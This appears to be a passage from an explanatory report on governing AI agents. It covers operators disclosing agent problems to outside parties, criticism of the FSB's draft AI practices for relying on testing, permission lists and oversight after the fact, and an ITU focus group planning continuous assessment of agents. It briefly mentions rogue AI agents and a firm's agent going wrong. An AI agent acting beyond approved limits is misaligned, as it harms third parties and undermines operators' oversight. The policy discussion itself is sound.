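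Outside parties depend on the operator to tell them what happened. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Supplier B would be exposed in this way if Firm A found a problem with its agent and did not disclose it.

Financial regulators may lean more towards oversight and later accountability. Erik P complains that the FSB's draft practices for adopting AI rely on testing, permission lists, human oversight and accountability after harm, none of which governs the action as it happens. He also notes that the draft itself says people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. The draft is out for consultation, so the final version may differ.

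The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has set up a focus group on trust and identity. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, the group treats an agent's identity separately from whether the agent can be expected to stay within approved limits. It plans reference designs, ways for different identity systems to work together, and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents as they operate. Continuous assessment falls between checking before an act and auditing after it, because it reviews past actions to decide whether the agent may continue.

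The group scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and its second for January 2027 in Geneva. It reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's standards group for security, which would have to turn any proposals into formal recommendations.
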